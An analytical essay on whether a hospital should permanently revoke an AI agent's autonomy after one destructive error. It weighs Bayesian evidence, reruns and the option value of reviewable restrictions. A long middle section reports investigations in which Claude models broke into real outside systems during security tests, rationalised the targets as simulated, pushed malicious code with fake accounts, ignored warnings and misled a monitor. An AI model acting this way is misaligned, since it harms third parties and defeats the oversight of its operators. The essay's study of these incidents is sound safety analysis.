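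The hospital probably doesn't know *q*, since few employers measure how often their staff nearly destroy something. Its own staff went months without noticing that the backup job was skipping the volume, which is a reason to doubt their reliability. But there are reasons to expect people to do better on some tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. A technician might have heard what the volume was for. People also work more slowly, which may give a colleague time to intervene, so their mistakes could do less damage as well as happen less often.

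Taleb and colleagues respond to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), a longer version of Sunstein's criticism, by arguing that he fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. If only one option could end civilisation, pointing out that the other also has risks doesn't help much. This is a good answer when only one option carries that danger, but the hospital could lose the same records under either policy. Sunstein's objection therefore still applies, and Policy A's defenders need evidence that the replacement is safer.

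### What the hospital gives up

Premise 5 is harder to defend than a comparison of one $50 task with a $100 million loss suggests, because Policy A gives up the benefit of every future task. At 200 tasks a day, that benefit is $3.65 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, receiving that amount every year forever is worth $73 million today, not far below the loss.

Some of that money would otherwise pay for care. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million that people spend on it, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. He doesn't endorse any of these figures, and they are more than 20 years old. If they were roughly right for the hospital, Policy A would cause one death every two to 14 years.

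The best defence of premise 5 is that under Policy A the agent can still propose actions for a technician to approve. If approval takes six minutes and a technician costs $50 an hour, the restriction costs the hospital only $5 a task. The break-even risk then falls to 5 in 100 million, so even a much safer agent would fail the test. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* recommends a related arrangement, in which an agent asks a human mentor for help instead of learning about dangerous actions by trying them.

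That paper deals with occasional requests, though. Approving all 200 tasks would take 20 hours of staff time a day, and technicians who have to do this every day will probably start to skim, which would take less time but catch fewer mistakes.

The hospital could instead give the work to a different AI agent, but this conflicts with premise 4. If no safe test could show that the old agent's risk is gone, it is hard to see how one could show that the new agent's risk is low.

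Permanence also undermines one of the usual arguments for caution. The specification in *SIGMA* favours giving up a possible benefit because people can usually return to a missed opportunity but can't reverse a catastrophe. The hospital can return to the opportunity under a restriction that allows review, but Policy A makes the loss permanent. Some missed benefits can't be recovered even if a restriction is later lifted. For example, if overworked technicians install a security update late, an attacker could destroy patients' records in the meantime.

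Shah and colleagues argue that deciding to forgo the benefits of advanced AI requires significant evidence and careful consideration. They work for a company that sells AI, and they have far larger benefits in mind than server cleanup. Still, the hospital should at least estimate what it would lose before it permanently revokes the agent's access.

### Whether to wait for an error at all

The argument supports a stricter policy than revocation after one error. If a single catastrophe would be unacceptable, repetition makes one nearly certain, and no test can show that an agent is safe, then the hospital should never have let any agent delete data. The argument doesn't depend on the accident, because these premises were just as true the day before.

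Some AI safety research points toward permanent revocation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models expected harm as the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how widely the harm spreads. Its central result is that when harm is irreversible, neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for prevention, which here means removing the agent's ability to do the harm. An operator can do that before anything goes wrong.

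Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could bar AI from the rare settings where a mistake would be too harmful. Such a ban would apply even to an agent with a perfect record. They mention it alongside milder measures, such as releasing a system in stages and separately checking that an action is safe. They don't seem to expect much need for a ban, because their paper is about harm to humanity as a whole and they think it relatively implausible that a mistake alone could cause that, partly because industries where mistakes are a major concern already take precautions. So they offer little support for barring agents from ordinary hospital work, and none for waiting until an agent has made an error before barring it.

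Defenders of Policy A therefore face a dilemma. If the hospital had no good reason before the accident to think that the agent's risk was below 5 in 10 million, it should have kept every agent away from the delete command. If it did have good reason, then some kind of evidence can show that an agent is safe enough, and premise 4 is too strong.

The best reply from supporters of permanent revocation is that the hospital needs the error to tell which agent is more dangerous. Suppose it was running ten agents built on different models, which all looked equally good and whose average risk seemed tolerable. Then one deleted the records. If any of the ten is unusually dangerous, it is now most likely to be that one, so the hospital can revoke its autonomy and keep using the other nine. Banning all ten would have wasted the work of nine agents that may be perfectly good.

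The reply also weakens the dilemma, because evidence that justified trusting an agent at the start may not outweigh a later error. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that a single failure is enough to refute a claim of safety in general, while supporting one takes a very large number of successes when the chance of ruin is small.

However, this reply makes Policy A depend on premise 3 and on how much the hospital can learn from one error. If the ten agents were copies of the same model version, a fault in the model would count equally against all of them. The reply also makes it harder to justify ignoring what investigators find later. If the agent loses its autonomy because the error raised the hospital's estimate of the risk, learning that a technician mislabelled the volume should lower that estimate.

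## What one error reveals about an agent

The hospital should think worse of its agent after the deletion. How much worse depends on how common bad agents are and how much more likely a bad agent was than a good one to make this error. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

### One error with and without a track record

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of agents are sound and make a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, while the other 5% are defective and do so once in 100 tasks. Nobody can tell the two apart by inspecting them, so the hospital has to judge its agent by its work.

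If the agent makes a serious error on its first task, it is probably defective. Out of a million new agents, 50,000 would be defective, and 500 of those would make a serious error on their first task, as would 95 of the 950,000 sound agents. So 500 of the 595 agents that make this error, or about 84%, would be defective.

An agent that makes the same error after 1,000 clean tasks is almost certainly sound. A defective agent has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a serious error, while a sound agent has a 90% chance. Of the million agents, about two defective ones and 860,000 sound ones would get that far. Even after the error, the chance that the agent is defective is only about one in 4,000.

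Statisticians often do this calculation with odds. Before the agent has done any work, the odds that it is defective are 1 to 19. A defective agent is 100 times as likely as a sound one to err on a given task, so an error multiplies the odds by 100. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio. A clean task multiplies the odds by about 0.99, so it takes about 460 clean tasks to cancel out one error. The order makes no difference, so 1,000 clean tasks after the error would be as reassuring as 1,000 before it, if the hospital could safely let the agent do them.

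The track record also changes how much the hospital can afford to lose per error. After an error on the first task, the agent's expected risk of another serious error is about one in 119 per task. If autonomy is worth $50 a task, autonomy pays only if the average serious error costs less than about $5,900. After 1,000 clean tasks and one error, the risk is close to one in 10,000 and the limit is about $490,000, but a one-strike rule treats both agents the same way.

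Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody knows the real rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only one agent in 1,000 is defective, the chance of a defect after an error on the first task is 9% instead of 84%.

### Errors that any agent would make

The chance of an error also depends on the agent's circumstances. A technician may have labelled the volume as temporary storage, in which case almost any agent clearing disk space would have deleted it. If 90% of sound agents and 95% of defective ones would have made the same mistake, the deletion raises the chance that the agent is defective from 5% to only 5.3%.

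The same deletion can therefore be strong evidence against the agent or almost none, depending on whether the label was right, which nobody has checked yet. If it was wrong, the hospital has an urgent labelling problem that replacing the agent won't fix.

### Agents with a hidden fault

A clean record is reassuring only if ordinary work would have exposed a fault. Now suppose 94% of agents are sound, 5% are defective and 1% have a hidden fault. An agent with a hidden fault does every ordinary task perfectly but errs half the time in a rare high-stakes situation, such as when a server is about to run out of space and nothing on it is safe to delete. Sound and defective agents err as often in that situation as in any other.

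The hospital's agent completes 1,000 ordinary tasks, then makes a serious error in its first high-stakes situation. Out of a million agents, 10,000 have a hidden fault. All 10,000 complete the ordinary tasks, and 5,000 of them then fail in the high-stakes situation. About 85 sound agents also complete the ordinary tasks and then fail. Probably no defective agents do, because hardly any get through the ordinary tasks. The chance that the hospital's agent has a hidden fault is therefore about 98%.

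Without the 1,000 clean tasks, the chance would have been 89%. The clean record makes a hidden fault more likely because it rules out an ordinary defect, leaving a hidden fault as the main explanation.

This gives defenders of Policy A their best answer to the argument from track records, but it depends on how common such agents are. The table varies only their share.

| Share of agents with a hidden fault | Chance that this agent has one, after the error | Chance of an error in the next high-stakes situation |
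|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Even a manager who thinks that hidden faults affect one agent in a million should expect this agent to fail in 0.3% of high-stakes situations, 30 times the rate for a sound agent. It would be hard to justify giving it back the same power the next morning. But an agent with a hidden fault by definition performs ordinary tasks perfectly, so the hospital would have no reason to stop it restarting crashed services, unless the hospital can't recognise a high-stakes situation before the agent is in one.

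The 98% figure also depends on sound agents staying reliable under pressure. If the situation is so confusing that even sound agents err one time in 100, the chance of a hidden fault falls to 37%. To find out whether it is that confusing, the hospital would need to know how other agents behave in the same situation.

### Copies and reruns

After an AI model makes a serious error, its operator can come close to repeating the situation that led to it. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an operator with a complete log can restore everything the model had in front of it just before the error and run it again, more than once if needed. This is nearly impossible with people. If a surgeon makes a fatal mistake, nobody can send her back into the same operation with no memory of how it ended, or send in 20 colleagues to see what they would do.

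A model's output is usually partly random, so the reruns will differ. If the agent deletes the volume in 80 of 100 reruns, the original error was not a fluke. If it does so only once, the hospital was unlucky, but even a fault that rare will cause losses if enough hospitals meet the same situation. To test a possible cause, the operator can change one detail and rerun the scenario. If the agent deletes a volume labelled "patient archive" as often as one labelled "temporary", the label was not the cause.

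Copies of a model version share any fault in its weights, so an error or a clean task by one copy is evidence about all of them. A hospital whose agent fails on its first day could look at the record of 100,000 similar tasks that copies have done elsewhere. A clean record would be good evidence against an ordinary defect, but it would do little to rule out a hidden fault unless some of those tasks were high-stakes. Copies can also have different instructions, tools and permissions, so an error caused by one hospital's set-up may not be evidence against copies used elsewhere.

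A hospital that rents its model can rerun the task in which the agent erred only if the developer keeps the same version available and the log is complete. It also can't rerun a deletion on a live server, so somebody has to simulate the server's responses, and the simulation may be wrong.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed example of such an investigation. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

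The models' task was to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of this.

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on the set-up. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not behave as its developers intend. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that real systems were part of the exercise.

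Anthropic was also encouraged by how the three models differed. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

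### The revised explanation

Less than six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and changed its diagnosis. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, where a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

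One experiment showed that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but almost never did so in the middle of its task. Researchers took the results that the model had received during its incident and showed them one at a time to fresh instances of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

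Anthropic also reran the three original incidents with altered evidence. The table compares what it found for each model.

| Model | How it treated its target | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Mostly wrote that it was simulated | An unmistakable statement that the target was live |
| Internal research model | Tested whether it was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later stopped | Reasoning that already stated the target was real, or a permitted way to give up |
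| Opus 4.7 | Knew that it was real, but assumed it had permission | A clear order that access was prohibited |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Assumed that it was part of the exercise | Anthropic published no comparable reruns |

Opus 4.7 was the easiest to correct. It engaged with the real target in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When researchers added a notice denying permission, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than changing anything. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Anthropic had never told the models which systems were off limits, so a clearer instruction might have been enough.

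Mythos 5 is more worrying. Researchers reran it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan to publish malicious software in a public repository. When there were signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without them. But it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. One unmistakable line stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

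Reminders quickly lost their effect. When researchers told Mythos 5 to leave all other systems alone, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. This is alarming for operators who rely on a warning at the start of a long task.

The internal research model had given Anthropic its most encouraging result in July. Researchers reran it from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to 10 further actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so its good behaviour in the original incident may have been mostly luck. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped eventually with more actions. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop.

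However, the set-up also strongly affected this model's behaviour. Its original target had gone offline partway through, and it had no approved way to give up. When researchers let it give up without penalty, it abandoned the task in every rerun within four steps of discovering the problem. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during its actual incident, after accidentally making its target unreachable. It tried eight times before the session ended, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It still broke into somebody else's system, so a one-strike rule for unauthorised access would treat it exactly like Mythos 5.

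Anthropic found a likely contributor to the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, though no single cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because its staff found it much more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This suggests that part of the fault is in the weights, so every copy of Mythos 5 has it and a differently trained version may have less of it.

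### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Reruns start partway through a run, after the model has already made some bad choices. To see how often models would behave badly on their own, Anthropic built simulated security tasks that could only be solved by going out of bounds. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did this in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and five other models ranged from 12% to 39%.

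An operator can learn much more from many runs than from one. Suppose a hospital can't tell whether its model behaves like Mythos 5 or like Opus 5, and thinks both equally likely. Based on these figures, the chance that it behaves like Mythos 5 is 73% after one severely harmful run and over 99% after five in a row.

The results also depend on the situation, so a model can be dangerous in one kind of task and fine in another that looks similar. In a set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by getting around the limits of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 highest, at 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model here as well. In a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, however, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack.

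Anthropic doubts that the rates predict real behaviour. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every severely harmful run, the model had written that some part of its surroundings was fake, which was correct because the run was a simulation.

A separate investigation for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that correctly recognises a test might behave better in reality, but the recommendation seems right because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when its surroundings were real. If an agent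 is careful only when it thinks the consequences are real, its operator is relying on it to judge correctly when they are.

### A second investigation of Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 security tests with internet access deliberately switched on. It found 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to add malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

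Reruns again help show how much of an error is due to the model rather than the situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. If this had been the hospital's agent, the hospital could no longer argue that any model would have done the same.

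Warnings worked much better before the attack began than during it. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the rate fell from 83% to 13% when Anthropic's researchers warned the model beforehand about harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when the researchers showed it that the people were real.

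AISI's results were worse. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that editing Mythos 5's summary of its own progress to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the attack rate. Kumari adds that the model carried on even when the researchers told it that its actions could cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent.

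Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is why, their better results overstate how safe they are.

There are still no outside findings on the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The updates METR had listed up to November 5 include two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but no findings on these incidents. Their absence is not necessarily a bad sign, because Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR also wants investigations of serious incidents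 to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment led to it, according to The Decoder. Until METR publishes its findings, most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models.

### How plausible is a hidden fault?

Mythos 5 looks a lot like the agent with a hidden fault. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, and they had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The harmful behaviour was also very rare across all the tests. The three incidents in the July review came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Those runs involved several models, so this is not the rate for Mythos 5. Yet in simulations of the situation that caused trouble, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful four times out of five.

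The incidents show that hidden faults are more than a thought experiment, but not that 1% of agents have one. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But its coding tests give reason to doubt that the problem is confined to security work. A hospital's agent could easily face an impossible task with unclear limits, such as an order to free 500 gigabytes on a server where every file matters.

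The fault was also easier to find once somebody knew where to look. Anthropic has added these scenarios to its standard tests, so the same fault should be less likely to go undetected in later models. Other faults may still be hidden in situations nobody has thought to test.

### When one error is enough

One error is strong evidence against an agent when sound agents would almost never make it with the same information and the agent's record contains few comparable situations. If the hospital's agent deleted a volume clearly marked as patient records, and it had never had to choose between files that all mattered, 1,000 successful security updates shouldn't reassure anyone. But if the volume was wrongly marked as temporary, and the agent had left alone hundreds of volumes correctly marked as patient records, the error reveals very little about the agent.

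The morning after the deletion, the hospital doesn't know which of these happened, and its first guess could easily be wrong. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. Anthropic's researchers initially put too much weight on what the models had written, and the same text misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

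A defender of Policy A could take this as support, because Anthropic's first diagnosis was too lenient and a rule that ignores diagnoses would have been right to take away Mythos 5's autonomy. That is a good reason not to restore an agent's powers based on an early, reassuring explanation. But the same rule would have permanently revoked the autonomy of Opus 4.7, which left the real target alone when researchers clearly told it to.

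That morning, the hospital can revoke the agent's permission to delete without knowing what caused the error. Before the hospital makes any decision final, someone should rerun the agent repeatedly on a copy of the server, with the volume labelled correctly, and count how often it deletes the records.

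## The value of a restriction that can be reviewed

In a month, the hospital will know much more about the deletion than it does on the first morning, because somebody will have checked the label, read the logs and rerun the task. Two economics papers from 1974, both about environmental damage, help explain how this should affect the choice between Policy A and Policy B.

### Forests and ring roads

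*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered whether planners should destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that people make irreversible choices too often when they follow the conventional method of comparing the forests' estimated average value with the road's value and choosing the larger, even if they are not averse to risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) found that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity that harms the environment, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some extent.

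The conventional cost-benefit calculation goes wrong because it treats the choice as now or never. Planners who leave a forest alone this year can still build there next year, when they may know more about what lives in it, but if they build now, they can't undo it. The calculation leaves out what economists call quasi-option value, which is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains the term in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis.

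A restriction that can be reviewed can have a large value even when the irreversible choice looks much better. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses the example of a wild relative of maize from a remote part of Mexico, which regrows every year and resists several major viruses. Planners must decide whether to develop the land where it grows before anybody knows if the plant is useful. On the paper's partly invented figures, the expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. Waiting still has a quasi-option value of $328 million, so immediate development makes sense only if it brings in at least that much more than preservation in the meantime.

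Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that waiting has this value only if people learn from it and are still free to act on what they learn. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) note in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the result holds for all-or-nothing choices even when waiting has a cost.

For the hospital, the irreversible harm would come from failing to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) analyses a similar problem with pollution. An authority that controls pollution now can let it resume if it later learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it does nothing and the lake dies, controls won't bring it back. The hospital can likewise return the agent's powers if the label turns out to have been wrong, but if the agent stays at work and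 deletes another volume, the records can't be recovered. That is a good argument for restricting the agent the same morning.

The same reasoning counts against making the restriction permanent. In the OECD's example, planners can develop a forest, commit to preserving it forever, or preserve it for now and decide later. Preserving it for now is at least as good as committing to preserve it forever, because the planners can still choose preservation later, and it is better if there is any chance that development will turn out to be worth more. Policy A is like preserving the forest forever. It protects the remaining records as well as a suspension would, but the hospital has to ignore whatever the investigators find.

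*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this kind of precaution as giving something up to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. There is little point in restricting an AI agent for this reason if no one then considers the new information.

### A two-period model

A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the hospital plans for two periods of a few months each, and there is a 30% chance that its agent is defective. A sound agent with full autonomy is worth 10 to the hospital in each period. A defective agent with full autonomy destroys records straight away, and their absence costs the hospital 100 in that period and in any later one. An agent without autonomy does no good and no harm. A review takes up the first period and costs 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

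| Policy | If the agent is sound | If it is defective | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | +20 | −200 | −46 |
| Permanent revocation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspension for one period, no review | +10 | −100 | −23 |
| Suspension for one period, perfect review | +9 | −1 | +6 |

Suspending the agent's autonomy until a review is better than either restoring it now, which has a value of −46, or revoking it permanently, which has a value of 0. Suspension protects the records as well as permanent revocation does in the first period, and the hospital then restores autonomy only if the agent is sound. A now-or-never comparison omits this option and therefore favors permanent revocation. The quasi-option value is 7 before subtracting the cost of the review and 6 after.

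All of that value comes from the review. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) separates the value of learning from the simple option value, which is the value of merely being free to act later. In the hospital model, the simple option value is zero because, if the hospital learns nothing, the agent is as likely to be defective in the second period as in the first, so the hospital should leave it restricted. A suspension that expires without a review is worth −23, which is worse than Policy A.

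The model also shows why the hospital might suspend an agent that it expects to be worth keeping. If the chance of a defect is only 8%, leaving the agent alone for both periods is worth 2.4, so the hospital would keep it running on a now-or-never comparison. Suspending it for a perfect review is worth 8.2. Reviewing the agent while it works wouldn't help, because a defective agent would destroy the records before the review ended. If the chance of a defect is below about 5%, leaving the agent alone is worth more than suspending it.

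### How reliable the review must be

No real review is perfect. Let *q* now be the chance that the review passes a defective agent, and assume for the moment that it passes every sound one. The agent has a 30% chance of being defective, and each mistaken pass loses 100, so suspension is worth 6 − 30*q*. Permanent revocation is better when *q* is above 0.2.

The choice depends heavily on the size of the loss. If missing records would cost 10,000 instead of 100, suspension is worth 6 − 3,000*q*, and permanent revocation is better once *q* is above 0.002. To justify suspension, the hospital would need a review that catches at least 499 out of every 500 defective agents.

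In general, let *s* be the chance that the agent is sound, *b* the benefit of restoring a sound agent's autonomy, *L* the loss from restoring a defective one's, and *c* the cost of the review. A review beats permanent revocation only if

*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L* + *c*

The table gives the highest *q* the hospital could accept, with *b* at 10 and *c* at 1. All the chances of a defect except the 30% come from earlier examples: a mislabelled volume that nearly any agent would have deleted (5.3%), an error on an agent's first task (84%), and an agent that probably has a hidden fault (98%).

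| Chance of a defect | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | Any | 16% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 84% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 98% | None | None | None |

How accurate a review must be also depends on how much the error reveals about the agent. A fairly crude review is enough if the error reveals almost nothing, but hardly any review is good enough if the error is damning. At 98%, even a review that never made a mistake would not be worth doing.

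The model overstates the value of suspension by assuming that the review passes every sound agent, when real reviews will fail some. If this one wrongly fails half of them, suspension is worth only 2.5 − 30*q* in the original example, and the highest *q* the hospital can accept falls from 20% to about 8%. But the model also understates the value of suspension by counting only one period of a sound agent's work after the review, which reduces the work lost to permanent revocation. If a defective agent would cause a single loss of 10,000, counting ten periods instead of one raises the highest acceptable *q* from 0.2% to 2.3%.

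### Estimating the forgone benefit

The forgone benefit, *b*, may be the least certain number in the condition. It is the difference between what a sound agent would achieve and what the hospital would get from its next best arrangement, not the full value of the agent's work.

The earlier figures for the agent illustrate this. It does 200 tasks a day, and its autonomy is worth $50 a task if the work would otherwise go undone, but only $5 a task if a technician can approve each proposal. Assume again that there is a 30% chance of a defect, that restoring a defective agent's autonomy would lead to a single $100 million loss, and that a review costs $100,000. With a 5% discount rate, the results are as follows.

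| What the hospital would do otherwise | Benefit of autonomy per year | Value today | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all the work undone | $3.65 million | $73 million | Any |
| Have technicians approve every task | $365,000 | $7.3 million | 17% |
| The same, but with a higher risk of a security breach | $565,000 | $11.3 million | 26% |
| Have technicians approve only 10 deletions a day | $18,250 | $365,000 | 0.5% |

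The third row includes harm that the agent would have prevented. Suppose approvals hold up urgent security updates for a few days, and the delay raises the yearly chance of a $20 million breach from 2% to 3%. That adds $200,000 a year to the cost of the restriction. Restricting the agent also carries risks, so an estimate that counts only the agent's possible errors is one-sided.

Everyone at the hospital remembers the deletion, but any breaches the agent prevented are easy to miss because nobody saw them. The hospital can get some idea of this benefit during the suspension by recording what the agent proposes and when, and what the technicians eventually do. If the technicians install the same updates four days later, the hospital has measured the delay, but it still has to guess how much four days matter. I expect two competent security teams would give very different answers.

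Cheap substitutes reduce the forgone benefit, sometimes to almost nothing. If technicians only have to approve ten deletions a day, permanent approval costs the hospital $18,250 a year, and a review would have to be extremely reliable to justify ending it. The forgone benefit also shrinks if the hospital expects to replace the agent with a better one in six months, although the replacement would need checking too. At $5 a task, restoring the old agent's autonomy until then is worth about $180,000, and the highest acceptable *q* falls to roughly 0.1%. So the case against permanence is weak for a narrow revocation that staff can easily work around, though it remains strong for a broad one.

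Some agents are hard to replace. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for AI agents in which the owner would narrow an agent's scope instead of revoking its authority where full termination would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on notice periods before anything went wrong. That seems wise, because a hospital that waits until after an accident to consider what it would lose by terminating an agent will have to decide in a hurry.

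### Reviews that teach nothing

A defender of Policy A can object that the review won't reveal anything. If sound and defective agents pass equally often, a pass leaves the chance of a defect at 30%, and the hospital has wasted the money it spent on the review. The OECD accepts the general point that delaying a decision has no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

How far this applies depends on whether people can learn without taking the irreversible step, a distinction Fisher and Hanemann (1985) draw in *Quasi-Option Value*. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies offshore. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought this was the less common situation when the uncertainty is about environmental damage.

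Economists disagree about how society learns of AI's dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the dangers of a new technology as time passes, however many industries use it. It concludes that adoption should be gradual, because some industries may be unable to switch back after a disaster. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms come to light only through real use. This second assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. In Gans's model, even a somewhat pessimistic planner may accept an expected loss at first to learn about the harms.

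Checking the label and rerunning the task on a copy of the server are both lab learning. A hidden fault that appears only when a real server fills up is harder to find this way. But letting the agent act freely to see what happens would be a terrible experiment. In the two-period model, its value is −46, the same as no restriction, because the hospital learns of the defect only after the records are lost. Even if the hospital could repair the damage after one period and then remove the agent, the experiment's value would be −16, and it would be better than permanent revocation only if the chance of a defect were below one in six.

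If reviewers can't distinguish sound agents from defective ones, the hospital should leave the restriction in place and save the cost of the review. That justifies skipping a review this year, but not promising never to hold one, because better tests may become available. Fisher and Hanemann's pollution model allows for information that arrives gradually over several periods. Diagnoses can also change quickly, as Anthropic's diagnosis of its models' behaviour did in less than six weeks.

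But waiting alone isn't enough. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, assumes that a company learns something specific to its own organisation by running a limited pilot but not by merely waiting. The hospital's equivalent of a pilot is to let the agent keep proposing actions for technicians to approve. Policy A also allows this, but under it the hospital could spend years collecting evidence about the agent after promising not to use that evidence.

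### Reviews that cause harm

A review can also be dangerous, because an agent tested on a live server may destroy more records. Suppose a defective agent has a 1% chance of doing so during the test. If the loss would be 100, this adds 0.3 to the expected loss from the review, which the hospital can tolerate. If the loss would be 10,000, it adds 30, far more than the 7 that a perfect review could gain. Investigators should therefore use a copy of the server to test any agent that could cause a very large loss.

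Repeated reviews make it more likely that a defective agent will pass, and managers who want the agent back may ask for another review every time it fails. If each review has an independent 5% chance of passing a defective agent, the chance that at least one of them does is 23% after five reviews and 40% after ten. The hospital in the original example could accept a *q* of up to 20%, so the risk is too high by the fifth review.

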